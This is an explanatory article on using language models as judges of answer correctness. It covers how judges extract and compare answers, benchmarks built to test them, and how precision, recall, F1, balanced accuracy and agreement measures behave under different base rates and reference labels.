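# Language models as judges of answer correctness: measuring precision, recall and F1 against a stronger judge

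## What a correctness judge does and what it is checked against

A correctness judge decides whether another system's answer to a question is right. Both the judge and the system it grades are usually large language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text. Developers use these judges to compute published scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Researchers also use language models to grade style, helpfulness and safety, and the general term for all such grading is "LLM-as-a-judge". Correctness differs from these other qualities in that someone has usually written down the right answer beforehand.

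A judge can mistakenly accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). Counting these mistakes requires comparing the judge's verdicts with those of a more trustworthy source. Precision, recall and F1 are computed from these counts, so errors in that source's verdicts can make them inaccurate.

### From response to verdict

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, a test set for judges in mathematics and the sciences, describe the task as a function of three inputs: a question Q, a response R and a reference answer A, the answer on record as correct. In slightly simplified notation:

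V = J(H(Q, R), A)

H determines whether the judge is given only the final answer or the whole response. J compares that text with A and returns the verdict V, which is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not.

Suppose the question is to find the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference answer is 1/2. A model writes three sentences of reasoning and ends with 0.5. The judge first finds the final answer in the text, which is easier if the model has put it in a marked place such as a LaTeX box. It then checks whether that answer is equivalent to the reference. The strings 0.5 and 1/2 differ but represent the same number, so the answer is correct. The judge writes a verdict, such as the word CORRECT or a single letter, and an ordinary script reads it and adds one to the count of correct answers.

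Errors can occur at any of these steps. The responses in VerifyBench average 4,553 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and often include rechecking and revision, so the last number in the text may not be the answer. Li and colleagues gave judges either the extracted answer or the full response. With only a few tokens allowed for the verdict, xVerify-9B-C, a model built to check answers, matched the human labels in 89.07% of cases when given the extracted answer and 90.96% when given the full response.

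A judge that sees the full text of a response needs a rule for bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a family of judge models and a test set, instructs the judge to ignore errors in the reasoning and compare only the final answers. Li and colleagues address the reverse case by counting a response as wrong if it derives the right result but then writes down a wrong one.

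A judge can fail completely if its verdict can't be read from its output. When Li and colleagues capped the judge's output at eight tokens, models that reason before they answer, such as the Qwen3 series, never produced a readable verdict. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens and the full response as input, Qwen3-14B had the highest overall accuracy of any judge they tried, 91.11%. Newer models still sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tested research integrity rather than answer correctness, GPT-5.5 returned a usable judgment for 99.50% of 21,600 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 95.47%, leaving 979 responses without a verdict. Whoever runs the evaluation must then decide whether to count a missing verdict as a rejection or exclude it. A stricter output format helps. For example, the judge prompt in *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) allows only a record with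 one true-or-false field.

### Judging without an answer key, and judging pairs

Some judges get no reference answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes a simple model in which such a judge works out its own solution, which is right with some probability c, and bases its verdict on whether the response matches it. One can estimate c by scoring the judge's own answers to the questions. If the verdict depends only on agreement, a judge that can solve 60% of the questions will reject about 40% of the correct responses, because its own wrong solution contradicts them. The model applies to questions with a single answer and no grading rubric. It underestimates the judge where a quick check exists, such as looking at the units or testing a boundary condition, since spotting an error can be easier than solving the problem.

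A judge with a reference answer only has to compare the response with it. The judge prompts in CompassVerifier prohibit solving the question again or doubting the reference answer. The judge still needs some knowledge, if only to recognise that "sodium chloride" and "NaCl" name the same substance.

Other judges compare two responses and pick the better one. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, trains a judge on pairs of responses, each pair with a preference label and the written feedback behind it. A preference does not show whether either response is correct, because one response is preferred even when both are wrong or both are right. Correctness judges therefore normally take one response at a time, a format that Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) call pointwise in *AutoVerifier*.

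### Rules, models and people

The grader that needs the least compute is a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules. Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, is the common choice for mathematics. Its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes three stages. First, the program searches the response using a ranked list of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the loosest, and prefers the last match. It then converts the match into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. Finally, it compares that expression with the reference. The evaluation framework OpenCompass wraps the same library and also reports how it parsed each answer, which helps explain why a correct answer was marked wrong.

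Math-Verify grades the coin question correctly, but a cruder rule does not, and which rule is used can depend on which packages are installed. PyTorch publishes a reward function for MATH, a set of competition problems, that tests symbolic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise strips whitespace and compares the strings. Without the library, the function marks 0.5 wrong when the answer key says 1/2.

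Zhao and colleagues compared several kinds of checker on four collections of labelled responses. Exact string matching was right 57.38% of the time on average and Math-Verify 65.80%. CompassVerifier-32B, a trained judge, reached 89.37%, and GPT-5.4-Mini, a general model working from each collection's official prompt, 91.03%. The gap overstates what a user would see on ordinary arithmetic, because these collections favour awkward cases and include many answers that are not mathematical at all. On VerifierBench, the CompassVerifier test set, exact matching scored 61.52%. About 61% of the responses there are wrong or invalid, so a program that rejected everything would have done about as well. (The names in this literature are easy to mix up. VerifierBench, the VerifyBench of Li and colleagues and another VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues are three separate test sets.)

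Fixed rules have trouble where equivalence depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact computation, though a grader may accept one for the other in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. Their system looks for recurring errors of this kind and handles the safe ones with small code modules that run before the model. With the prompt held fixed, the modules raised average accuracy from 91.29% to 93.05% and cut model calls by about a third.

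Many projects combine the methods. On two of its search benchmarks, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies rules first. A response that exactly matches the key passes, and any other response goes to a language model. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes the same order for questions about images. With this order, the model can correct the rules when they reject a right answer, but not when they accept a wrong one. Code from Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, calls a model first and uses rules only if the call fails. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) assigns graders by task: exact matching for one question set, Math-Verify for mathematics, a small Llama model for trivia and medicine, and test cases for programs.

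Human graders can do what the other two do and also notice when a question makes no sense. They are slow and expensive, and they need instructions as much as a model does. For VerifyBench, Li and colleagues had to tell graders that capitalisation does not matter, that common chemical names are as acceptable as official ones, and that an organism can be given either its Latin or its everyday name if the biology is right.

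### Invalid responses and faulty questions

Some responses contain nothing to grade because the model hit its length limit mid-sentence, repeated one phrase until it ran out of room, or declined to answer. Liu and colleagues have their judges label such responses invalid, rather than correct or incorrect.

Liu and colleagues built their test set, VerifierBench, from more than 1.3 million responses that 53 models gave to benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged each response, and the researchers discarded those on which all three agreed as too easy. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then judged the rest under several prompts. Responses that received the same verdict under every prompt went into the training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the others, and further filtering left the 2,817 responses in VerifierBench.

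| Human label | Responses | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,092 | 38.8% | The response gives √8 and the reference answer is 2√2 |
| Incorrect | 1,526 | 54.2% | An alphabetical list puts "octennial" before "ocean" |
| Invalid | 199 | 7.1% | A heat-transfer calculation breaks off in the middle of a word |

Multiple-choice questions are the largest group, with 891 responses, followed by sequences such as sorted lists (468), single numbers (434), short texts (354), formulas (343), questions with several parts (281) and a few yes-or-no items. Liu and colleagues left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear acceptable margin of error, so the remaining cases are hard but have clear answers. A judge's error rate on this set is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary responses, because the set excludes easy responses and they also removed some incorrect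 ones for balance. Before that removal, most of the disputed responses had turned out to be incorrect, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that model judges tend to accept wrong answers.

The annotation rules and the judge prompts define the invalid label differently. Annotators apply it to faulty responses, but also to faulty questions and faulty reference answers, such as one with a part missing. Under the prompts, the judge must assume that the question and reference answer are correct, so a judge that follows them cannot return "invalid" because of a faulty reference answer, even when the human label is invalid. Responses that reason at length without committing to an answer are incorrect under the annotation rules but invalid under one of the prompts.

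General models have trouble with the third category, invalid responses. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.1% accuracy across the four subject areas when Liu and colleagues counted invalid responses as incorrect, and 74.4% when it had to tell the two apart. CompassVerifier-32B, which was trained on such cases, fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%. The main published scores count invalid responses as incorrect, so labeling a truncated response incorrect does not lower a judge's score.

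Counting a missing answer as incorrect is defensible for a benchmark score, since neither earns credit. But it hides the cause of the failure, as a truncated response may be due to a length limit rather than a lack of ability. Zhang and colleagues tell their judge to mark a blank answer as incorrect, while the grading prompt in *The Future of Facts* (2026) has the judge extract the answer, separately flag whether it is clear and complete, and then compare it with the key.

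Some questions have no answer as stated, and the best response may be to say so. Under the CompassVerifier rules, a response that reasons carefully and then declares the question unanswerable is incorrect. This rule is sensible for answerable questions but unfair when the question really is unanswerable, as some are in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) instead has the judge decide whether a response mainly tries to solve the problem or concludes that it is unsolvable. On 100 responses, the judge's agreement with each of two human annotators was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The two annotators' agreement with each other was 0.96. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses separate judge prompts for questions with one answer, with several answers and with an ambiguous meaning. Its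 judge matched a human annotator in at least 98% of the sampled cases for each type.

### Four sources of truth

Testing a judge requires the true verdict on each response as well as the reference answer to the question. For the coin question, the reference answer is 1/2, so the true verdict is "correct" for the response "0.5" and "incorrect" for "0.05". Someone or something has to supply these verdicts. A model that supplies them is called a reference judge, and its verdicts are treated as the truth when another judge is tested. Researchers get the true verdicts from four sources.

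A rule-based checker costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. But a judge measured against it is marked wrong whenever the judge is right and the checker is not. For example, if the checker rejects "sodium chloride" because the answer key has "NaCl", a judge that accepts the answer is counted as making a false acceptance.

Human labels are the usual standard, but producing them takes expert time. VerifyBench used two annotators and a reviewer for each of its 3,989 responses. People also disagree, which limits how much a comparison with their labels can show. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), two annotators agreed on 93.7% of judgments, while the judge and the annotators agreed on 95.8%. The annotators could see the judge's decision before making their own, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the judge was the better grader.

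Comparisons with human graders show that some judges are stricter than people and others more lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge wrongly rejected answers in 10.8% of all cases and wrongly accepted them in only 0.9%. It tended to fail answers that were accurate but short on detail. *Unjamming Deferrals*, a 2026 study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, had GPT-5.4 and human raters score correctness from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 1.442, compared with 1.240 from the human raters, and agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.144). A judge that has passed a check on one kind of question may still need to be checked on another.

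A panel of models with human adjudication saves most of the human labour. Several models judge every response, and people review only the disagreements, as in the making of VerifierBench. The panel still needs several model calls per response, and it misses mistakes that all the models make, such as accepting the same wrong answer, because people don't review unanimous judgements.

The last option is to use a single stronger model as the reference, which can label every response in a large test set with one extra call per response. Its mistakes are treated as correct labels, so a judge that gets those cases right is scored as wrong. *Entropy Sentinel* uses Grok 4.1 Fast's verdicts as the ground truth, after a manual audit of 1,000 cases found 99% agreement with human judgment.

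*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, shows how much the choice of reference matters. Its judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with human labels on 278 of 300 responses, or 92.67%. On the same sample, it agreed with GPT-5.4 92.8% of the time and with DeepSeek-V3.2 84.7% of the time. Someone who took DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reference would therefore count about twice as many errors as someone who took GPT-5.4. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems when both use the same answer key, because a mistake in the key can mislead them both in the same direction.

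## Precision, recall and F1 for a judge

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 responses, 500 as correct and 500 as wrong, and a judge then grades the same responses. Each response falls into one of four groups, depending on its label and on the judge's verdict. A table of the four counts is a confusion matrix:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 475 true positives (TP) | 25 false negatives (FN), or false rejections |
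| Response is wrong | 100 false positives (FP), or false acceptances | 400 true negatives (TN) |

"Correct" is the positive class here, so a positive is a response that the judge accepts. All the usual measures come from these four counts:

- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Here it is 475/575, or 0.826.
- Recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, TP / (TP + FN), here 0.95. Other names for it are sensitivity and true positive rate.
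- Specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, TN / (TN + FP), here 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Here it is 0.884.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (TP + TN) / total, here 0.875.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, here also 0.875.
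- Youden's J is recall + specificity − 1, here 0.75. William Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating medical tests.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies close to the smaller one. A judge with precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. Youden's J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses or always gives the same verdict, and negative for one that does worse than chance.

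The formula for F1 omits true negatives (TN), so a judge gets no direct credit for rejecting wrong answers. This matters a great deal when most responses are correct.

### The effect of the base rate

Recall depends only on the correct responses and specificity only on the wrong ones, so neither changes if a test set has more of one kind. Precision combines the two groups. If p is the base rate (the share of responses that are correct), r is recall and s is specificity, then

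precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)(1 − s))

The term p·r is the share of all responses that are correct and accepted, and (1 − p)(1 − s) is the share that are wrong and accepted. When correct responses are rare, even a small rate of false acceptance can produce more accepted wrong answers than accepted right ones. F1 inherits this dependence:

F1 = 2·p·r / (p + p·r + (1 − p)(1 − s))

The table gives the results for the judge above, with recall 0.95 and specificity 0.80, on three sets of 1,000 responses.

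| Base rate | False rejections | False acceptances | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 20 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.935 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 0.826 | 0.884 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 10% | 5 | 180 | 0.345 | 0.507 | 0.815 | 0.875 |

The judge is equally good in every row, yet its F1 falls from 0.96 to 0.51. A published F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of correct answers in the test set. The same judge will get a much higher F1 when it grades a strong model on an easy benchmark than when it grades a weak model on a hard one.

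The calculation assumes that recall and specificity stay fixed as the base rate changes. They may not, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label every step in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad problems, then had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge the steps. All three judges caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more easily than mistakes by the other two solvers.

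High base rates create a worse problem, which is that F1 can rank a useless judge above a good one. Compare a judge that accepts everything with a careful judge on 1,000 responses, 900 of them correct:

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| Careful | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.860 | 0.90 |

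The first judge accepts every answer and makes 100 mistakes, all of them false acceptances. The careful judge makes 140, of which 135 are false rejections. The first judge has both higher F1 and higher accuracy. A judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. If the careful judge's error rates stay the same, its F1 is lower than this at any base rate above about 84%. Many current models score above 84% on older benchmarks.

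Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, but it can be noisy when few responses are wrong. With 900 correct responses and 100 wrong ones, a measured specificity of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. With 500 wrong responses, the margin is about 0.035. A test set for judges therefore needs enough wrong answers, even if the benchmark it represents produces few of them.

Precision is still the number to look at in rejection sampling, a common use of a judge in which a program draws responses from a model until the judge accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, note that with unlimited draws the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the judge's precision. They define the judge's "verifier gain" as its precision minus the model's own accuracy. In trials with 144 pairs of solver and judge, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement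 much better when the program could make ten attempts than when it could make three. The base rate belongs in this calculation because the benefit depends on how often the model is already right. With unlimited draws, the judge with recall 0.95 and specificity 0.80 would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 83%, but from 90% to only about 98%.

### The case for balanced accuracy

Developers often have several candidate judges and want a single number to choose between them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider which number to use when the aim is to compare models by how often they do something, such as pass a task or break a safety rule. They set three criteria for a suitable metric:

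- It should not change with the mix of classes in the test set.
- It should not depend on which class someone has chosen to call positive.
- It should reflect performance on both classes.

F1 fails all three criteria. Accuracy does not depend on which class is treated as positive, but it changes with the mix of correct and incorrect answers, and a judge can score well on a lopsided test set by always giving the majority verdict. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, does not depend on the choice of positive class either, but it also changes with the mix. Youden's J meets all three criteria, and it is the factor by which a judge shrinks the measured gap between two models. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because people find a scale from 0 to 1 easier to read.

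They illustrate the choice with two pairs of judges, one tested on detecting safety violations and the other on checking whether responses followed a required format. Each pair has a proprietary test set of 1,000 responses. In both sets, the positive class is the violation, not the correct answer. The F1 scores below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
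|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 | 50 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| False alarms | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 | 20 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In case 1, judge B scores higher on F1, macro-F1 and accuracy, and judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. In case 2, judge A scores higher on F1 and balanced accuracy, but judge B scores higher on accuracy because most responses are not violations. Collot and colleagues regard judge A as the right choice in both cases.

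That conclusion is less secure than they suggest. In case 1, judge A flags 196 responses and judge B flags 116, when the true number is 83. Without correction for the judges' errors, judge B therefore gives a closer estimate of the violation rate. In case 2, judge B never raises a false alarm, so the share of responses it flags varies less from one sample to the next. The number of responses needed to detect a small difference between two models is proportional to y(1 − y) / J², where y is the share that the judge flags. When both models break the rule about 20% of the time, this value is 1.29 for judge A and 0.96 for judge B. Telling the models apart therefore takes about a third more responses with judge A, despite its higher balanced accuracy.

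The broader evidence comes from a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario has three judges with random error rates and five models that violate a rule between 1% and 50% of the time. A metric succeeds if the judge with the best score on it also puts the most pairs of models in the right order.

| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
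| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Making violations rarer in the labelled set more than doubled the loss from using accuracy, while balanced accuracy still had the smallest loss. More labels helped every metric, but the improvement mostly levelled off beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

The size of these differences depends on an unrealistic population of judges. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's true positive rate and false positive rate independently from the range 0 to 1, so about half of the simulated judges are worse than chance. The choice of metric will probably matter less to developers choosing between three decent judges, whose error rates vary less. The simulation also gives each judge the same error rates on every model, whereas a judge that favours its own family of models has different error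 rates on that family.

### Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi

Many studies report how far a judge agrees with people, with a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The two common measures, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, have the same form:

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa calculates p_e from each grader's own acceptance rate. At a base rate of 90%, the judge from the first example accepts 87.5% of responses, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80. Actual agreement is 0.935, so kappa is 0.135 / 0.20 = 0.675. Scott's pi instead uses the average of the two acceptance rates for both graders, which gives almost the same result in this case.

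Collot and colleagues reject kappa and pi for choosing a judge. They argue that these measures show how consistently two graders label things, when what matters is how often the judge is right, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the correct labels are known. They add that both measures change with the base rate. In the running example, the judge with recall 0.95 and specificity 0.80 has a kappa of 0.75 at a base rate of 50%, but 0.42 at 10%.

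The argument about truth is weaker because it applies only if the reference labels are true. When they come from one annotator or a stronger model, they are another grader's opinions and may be wrong. The comparison then measures agreement, and kappa lets a reader compare the judge's agreement with people against people's agreement with each other. Kappa's correction for chance is also useful. Of the two judges at a 90% base rate, the one that accepts everything has a kappa of 0 and the careful one has 0.51, so kappa correctly ranks the careful judge higher, while F1 and accuracy do not.

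*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) makes the practical case for using pi. Its models are old by now, but its design is unusually clean. Nine models answered the same 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short reference answers. Eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules graded the answers, and each language model had to reply with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". Three people also graded a sample of 1,200 answers. On average they agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 0.96, so only one person graded each remaining answer.

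Most of the judges looked good on percentage agreement. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59. Some judges with more than 90% agreement gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human score. When pi was above 0.80, the gap was at most about 5 points. The best judges, Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, had a pi of 0.87 or 0.88.

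Thakur and colleagues had used kappa in an earlier version and switched to pi. Their reason is that kappa takes each grader's own acceptance rate as given, and so partly excuses a judge for being more lenient than people, which is one of the faults a test should reveal. The difference is usually small. (The formula for pi in their appendix is in fact the one for kappa, although they explain the distinction correctly elsewhere.)

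Their data also allow a comparison between pi and Youden's J. To measure leniency, they model a judge that applies the grading rules with some probability and otherwise guesses, with a bias towards "correct" or "incorrect". The formula they derive for that probability is recall + specificity − 1, which is J. Across the judges, J and pi have a correlation of 0.98, so on this test it hardly matters which one is used. One reason is that the classes were only moderately uneven, with people marking about 70% of the answers correct. Kappa and J are equal at a base rate of 50%, and the difference between them grows as the classes become more uneven. Two judges with the same J can still differ in pi on this test. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B both have a J of 0.63, but their pi values are 0.47 and 0.59.

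Neither measure predicted how well a judge would rank the nine models. A rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer had a pi of 0.64, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Llama-3 70B had a higher pi, 0.88, but a lower ranking correlation, 0.93. The rule was too strict with every model, which lowered all the scores but largely preserved their order.

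In *Judging the Judges*, precision and recall both tend to rise with pi, though loosely (R² is 0.21 for precision and 0.31 for recall). The paper is not entirely consistent about which of the two separates better judges from weaker ones. It attributes better agreement to higher recall and fewer false rejections in the introduction, but says in the conclusion that the weaker judges lack precision rather than recall. The counts fit the conclusion better. Many of the judges have a similar number of true positives, but the number of true negatives drops quickly as the judges get worse, so weak judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. Most judges also leaned towards "correct" in cases the model treated as guesses. The best judges, by contrast, make more false rejections than false acceptances.

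Readers can calculate all the other measures, including kappa and pi, from recall, specificity and the base rate, so reporting those three numbers avoids most of this argument.

### When "wrong" is the positive class

Some studies use the judge to detect mistakes, so they make "wrong" the positive class. In grading against a checklist, the positive class may be an unmet requirement. When "wrong" is the positive class, recall is the share of wrong answers the judge catches, which is specificity under the definitions above, and precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. For the judge with recall 0.95 and specificity 0.80, when 90% of answers are correct, F1 is 0.96 with "correct" as the positive class and 0.71 with "wrong". Balanced accuracy is 0.875 either way.

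The convention can change within a single paper. Thakur and colleagues sorted the mistakes in 900 answers by type and reported each judge's "recall" on them, meaning the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of the answer. A reader who mistook the second figure for recall on correct answers would conclude that the judge was far too strict, when it was too lenient on partial answers.

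Studies also differ in what they count as catching a fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether judges notice that a cited document is out of date, counts a fault as caught only if the judge names the document and says that a newer one has replaced it. Rejecting the answer for another reason does not count, so the same judge has lower recall than it would if any verdict of "incorrect" counted.

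### Two measures with the name F1

ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a mathematical solution, reports an "F1 score" that is the harmonic mean of recall and specificity. Precision plays no part in it. Pandit and colleagues use the same measure in *Hard2Verify* but call it Balanced F1 to avoid confusion:

Balanced F1 = 2 × recall × specificity / (recall + specificity)

The two versions of F1 can differ widely. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1 has a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a Balanced F1 of 24.7% when it judges individual steps. These scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones, which fits the researchers' finding that weak judges accept nearly everything. Since 58% of the steps are correct, its ordinary F1 would be about 75%. GPT-5 had fairly even error rates, so its balanced accuracy and Balanced F1 are close,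 at 86.5% and 85.8%.

Balanced F1 meets all three of Collot and colleagues' criteria, so those criteria alone are not enough to choose between it and balanced accuracy. It helps expose a judge that favors one verdict, since a judge that accepts everything scores 0. But a judge that flips a coin scores 50% on balanced F1, although its verdicts are equally uninformative, while both judges score 50% on balanced accuracy.

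### Missing verdicts

A judge's failure to return a usable verdict is different from an invalid response, which is a failure of the model under evaluation. Excluding cases where the judge returns no usable verdict can inflate its scores if those cases are the hard ones.

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security (2026)*, which tested how well judges assess the safety of AI agents' actions, has an extreme example. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 98.7% accuracy on one benchmark, but only on the 151 records for which it gave a valid judgment. Across all four benchmarks, it gave valid judgments 58.8% of the time.

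The safer rule is to keep every response in the denominator and give no credit for a missing verdict. Recall is then the number of correct responses accepted, divided by all correct responses, and specificity is the number of wrong responses rejected, divided by all wrong responses. Suppose the judge in the first example fails to return a verdict for one response in ten, equally often for correct and wrong responses. Its recall drops from 0.95 to 0.855, its specificity from 0.80 to 0.72 and its balanced accuracy from 0.875 to 0.79. Its precision does not change, because precision covers only accepted answers. Counting missing verdicts as rejections would be a mistake, because a judge that never produced output would then have perfect specificity.

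*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) follow the safer rule of keeping unreadable verdicts in the total. (This VerifierBench evaluates checking programs written by AI agents, and is unrelated to the VerifierBench of Liu and colleagues.) *SLMJury* also reports the share of readable verdicts separately, which is useful because a failure to answer and a wrong answer need different fixes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) counts invalid outputs as errors, and Qwen3.6 27B produced 174 in 5,172 judgments. The model lost three points on each of two sets of easy control questions, where the other language models made no mistakes. All of its losses there came from invalid outputs, so they reflect a problem with the service or the output format, not with its judgment.

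Other researchers exclude missing verdicts. Lu and colleagues discard any output without a boxed answer. *JudgeSense (2026)* has a better reason to leave out refusals. It measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt is reworded, and a judge that refused every time would otherwise count as perfectly consistent. It reports the number of usable pairs beside each score, repeats comparisons between judges on the items that all of them answered, and gives a version in which every refusal counts as a disagreement. Anyone who excludes missing verdicts from a test of correctness could take the same precautions.

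How much the treatment of unreadable judgments matters depends on the judge. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications (2025)*, 94.2% of 52,500 judgments were readable, but the smallest of the seven models gave unreadable ones 23% of the time. Whether unreadable judgments were counted as "correct", counted as "incorrect" or dropped changed a model's error rate by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the models.

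Forcing a judge's output into a fixed format prevents most missing verdicts. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable (2026)*, a script could not read about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts. With a fixed format, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark.

A script can also misread a verdict without reporting any failure. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs (2026)* describes a script that read a judge's verdicts on a small model's TriviaQA answers. It counted 190 as CORRECT, 10 as RETRACTED and none as INCORRECT, which implied that the model had answered every question correctly at the first attempt. The script looked for the string "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains it, so it recorded every rejection as an acceptance. The researchers noticed the error because they had read some of the wrong answers and knew that the count of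 zero was impossible.

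## Using a stronger model as the reference

The calculations so far require knowing which responses are correct. When there are no human verdicts, developers often treat a stronger model's verdicts as the truth. Omni-Judge, a small grader for olympiad mathematics, was rated against GPT-4o this way.

The argument for this has three premises:

- Human labels are scarce, so the realistic alternative is a much smaller test or none at all.
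- The stronger model is right more often than the judge under test, so most disagreements between them are the judge's mistakes.
- The two models' errors are unrelated, so the reference's mistakes add noise but do not flatter the judge.

Human labels are expensive. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, needed 1,248 of them to test judges that check citations. Six models labelled everything first, then a human reviewed all the decisions and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. A developer still needs some human labels, because nothing else can show whether the other two premises hold.

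### Whether the stronger model is right more often

The most direct test is to score cheap and expensive judges against people on the same responses. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) does this with IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs that experts marked from 0 to 7. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The table covers 200 proofs, of which the experts passed 57. Recall and specificity are calculated from the published agreement and F1.

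| Judge | Agreement with people | Recall | Specificity | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.91 | 0.86 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.79 | 0.89 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.93 | 0.83 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | 0.89 | 0.82 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.91 | 0.75 | $0.71 |

Two of the three cheap judges did about as well as the expensive ones, and the third, Gemma, was measurably worse. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people 2 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (90% confidence interval: 2 points worse to 6 points better) and cost about a hundredth as much. Its 87.5% agreement came from the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, but the conclusion that it is no more than 5 points worse than Opus still holds with that average.

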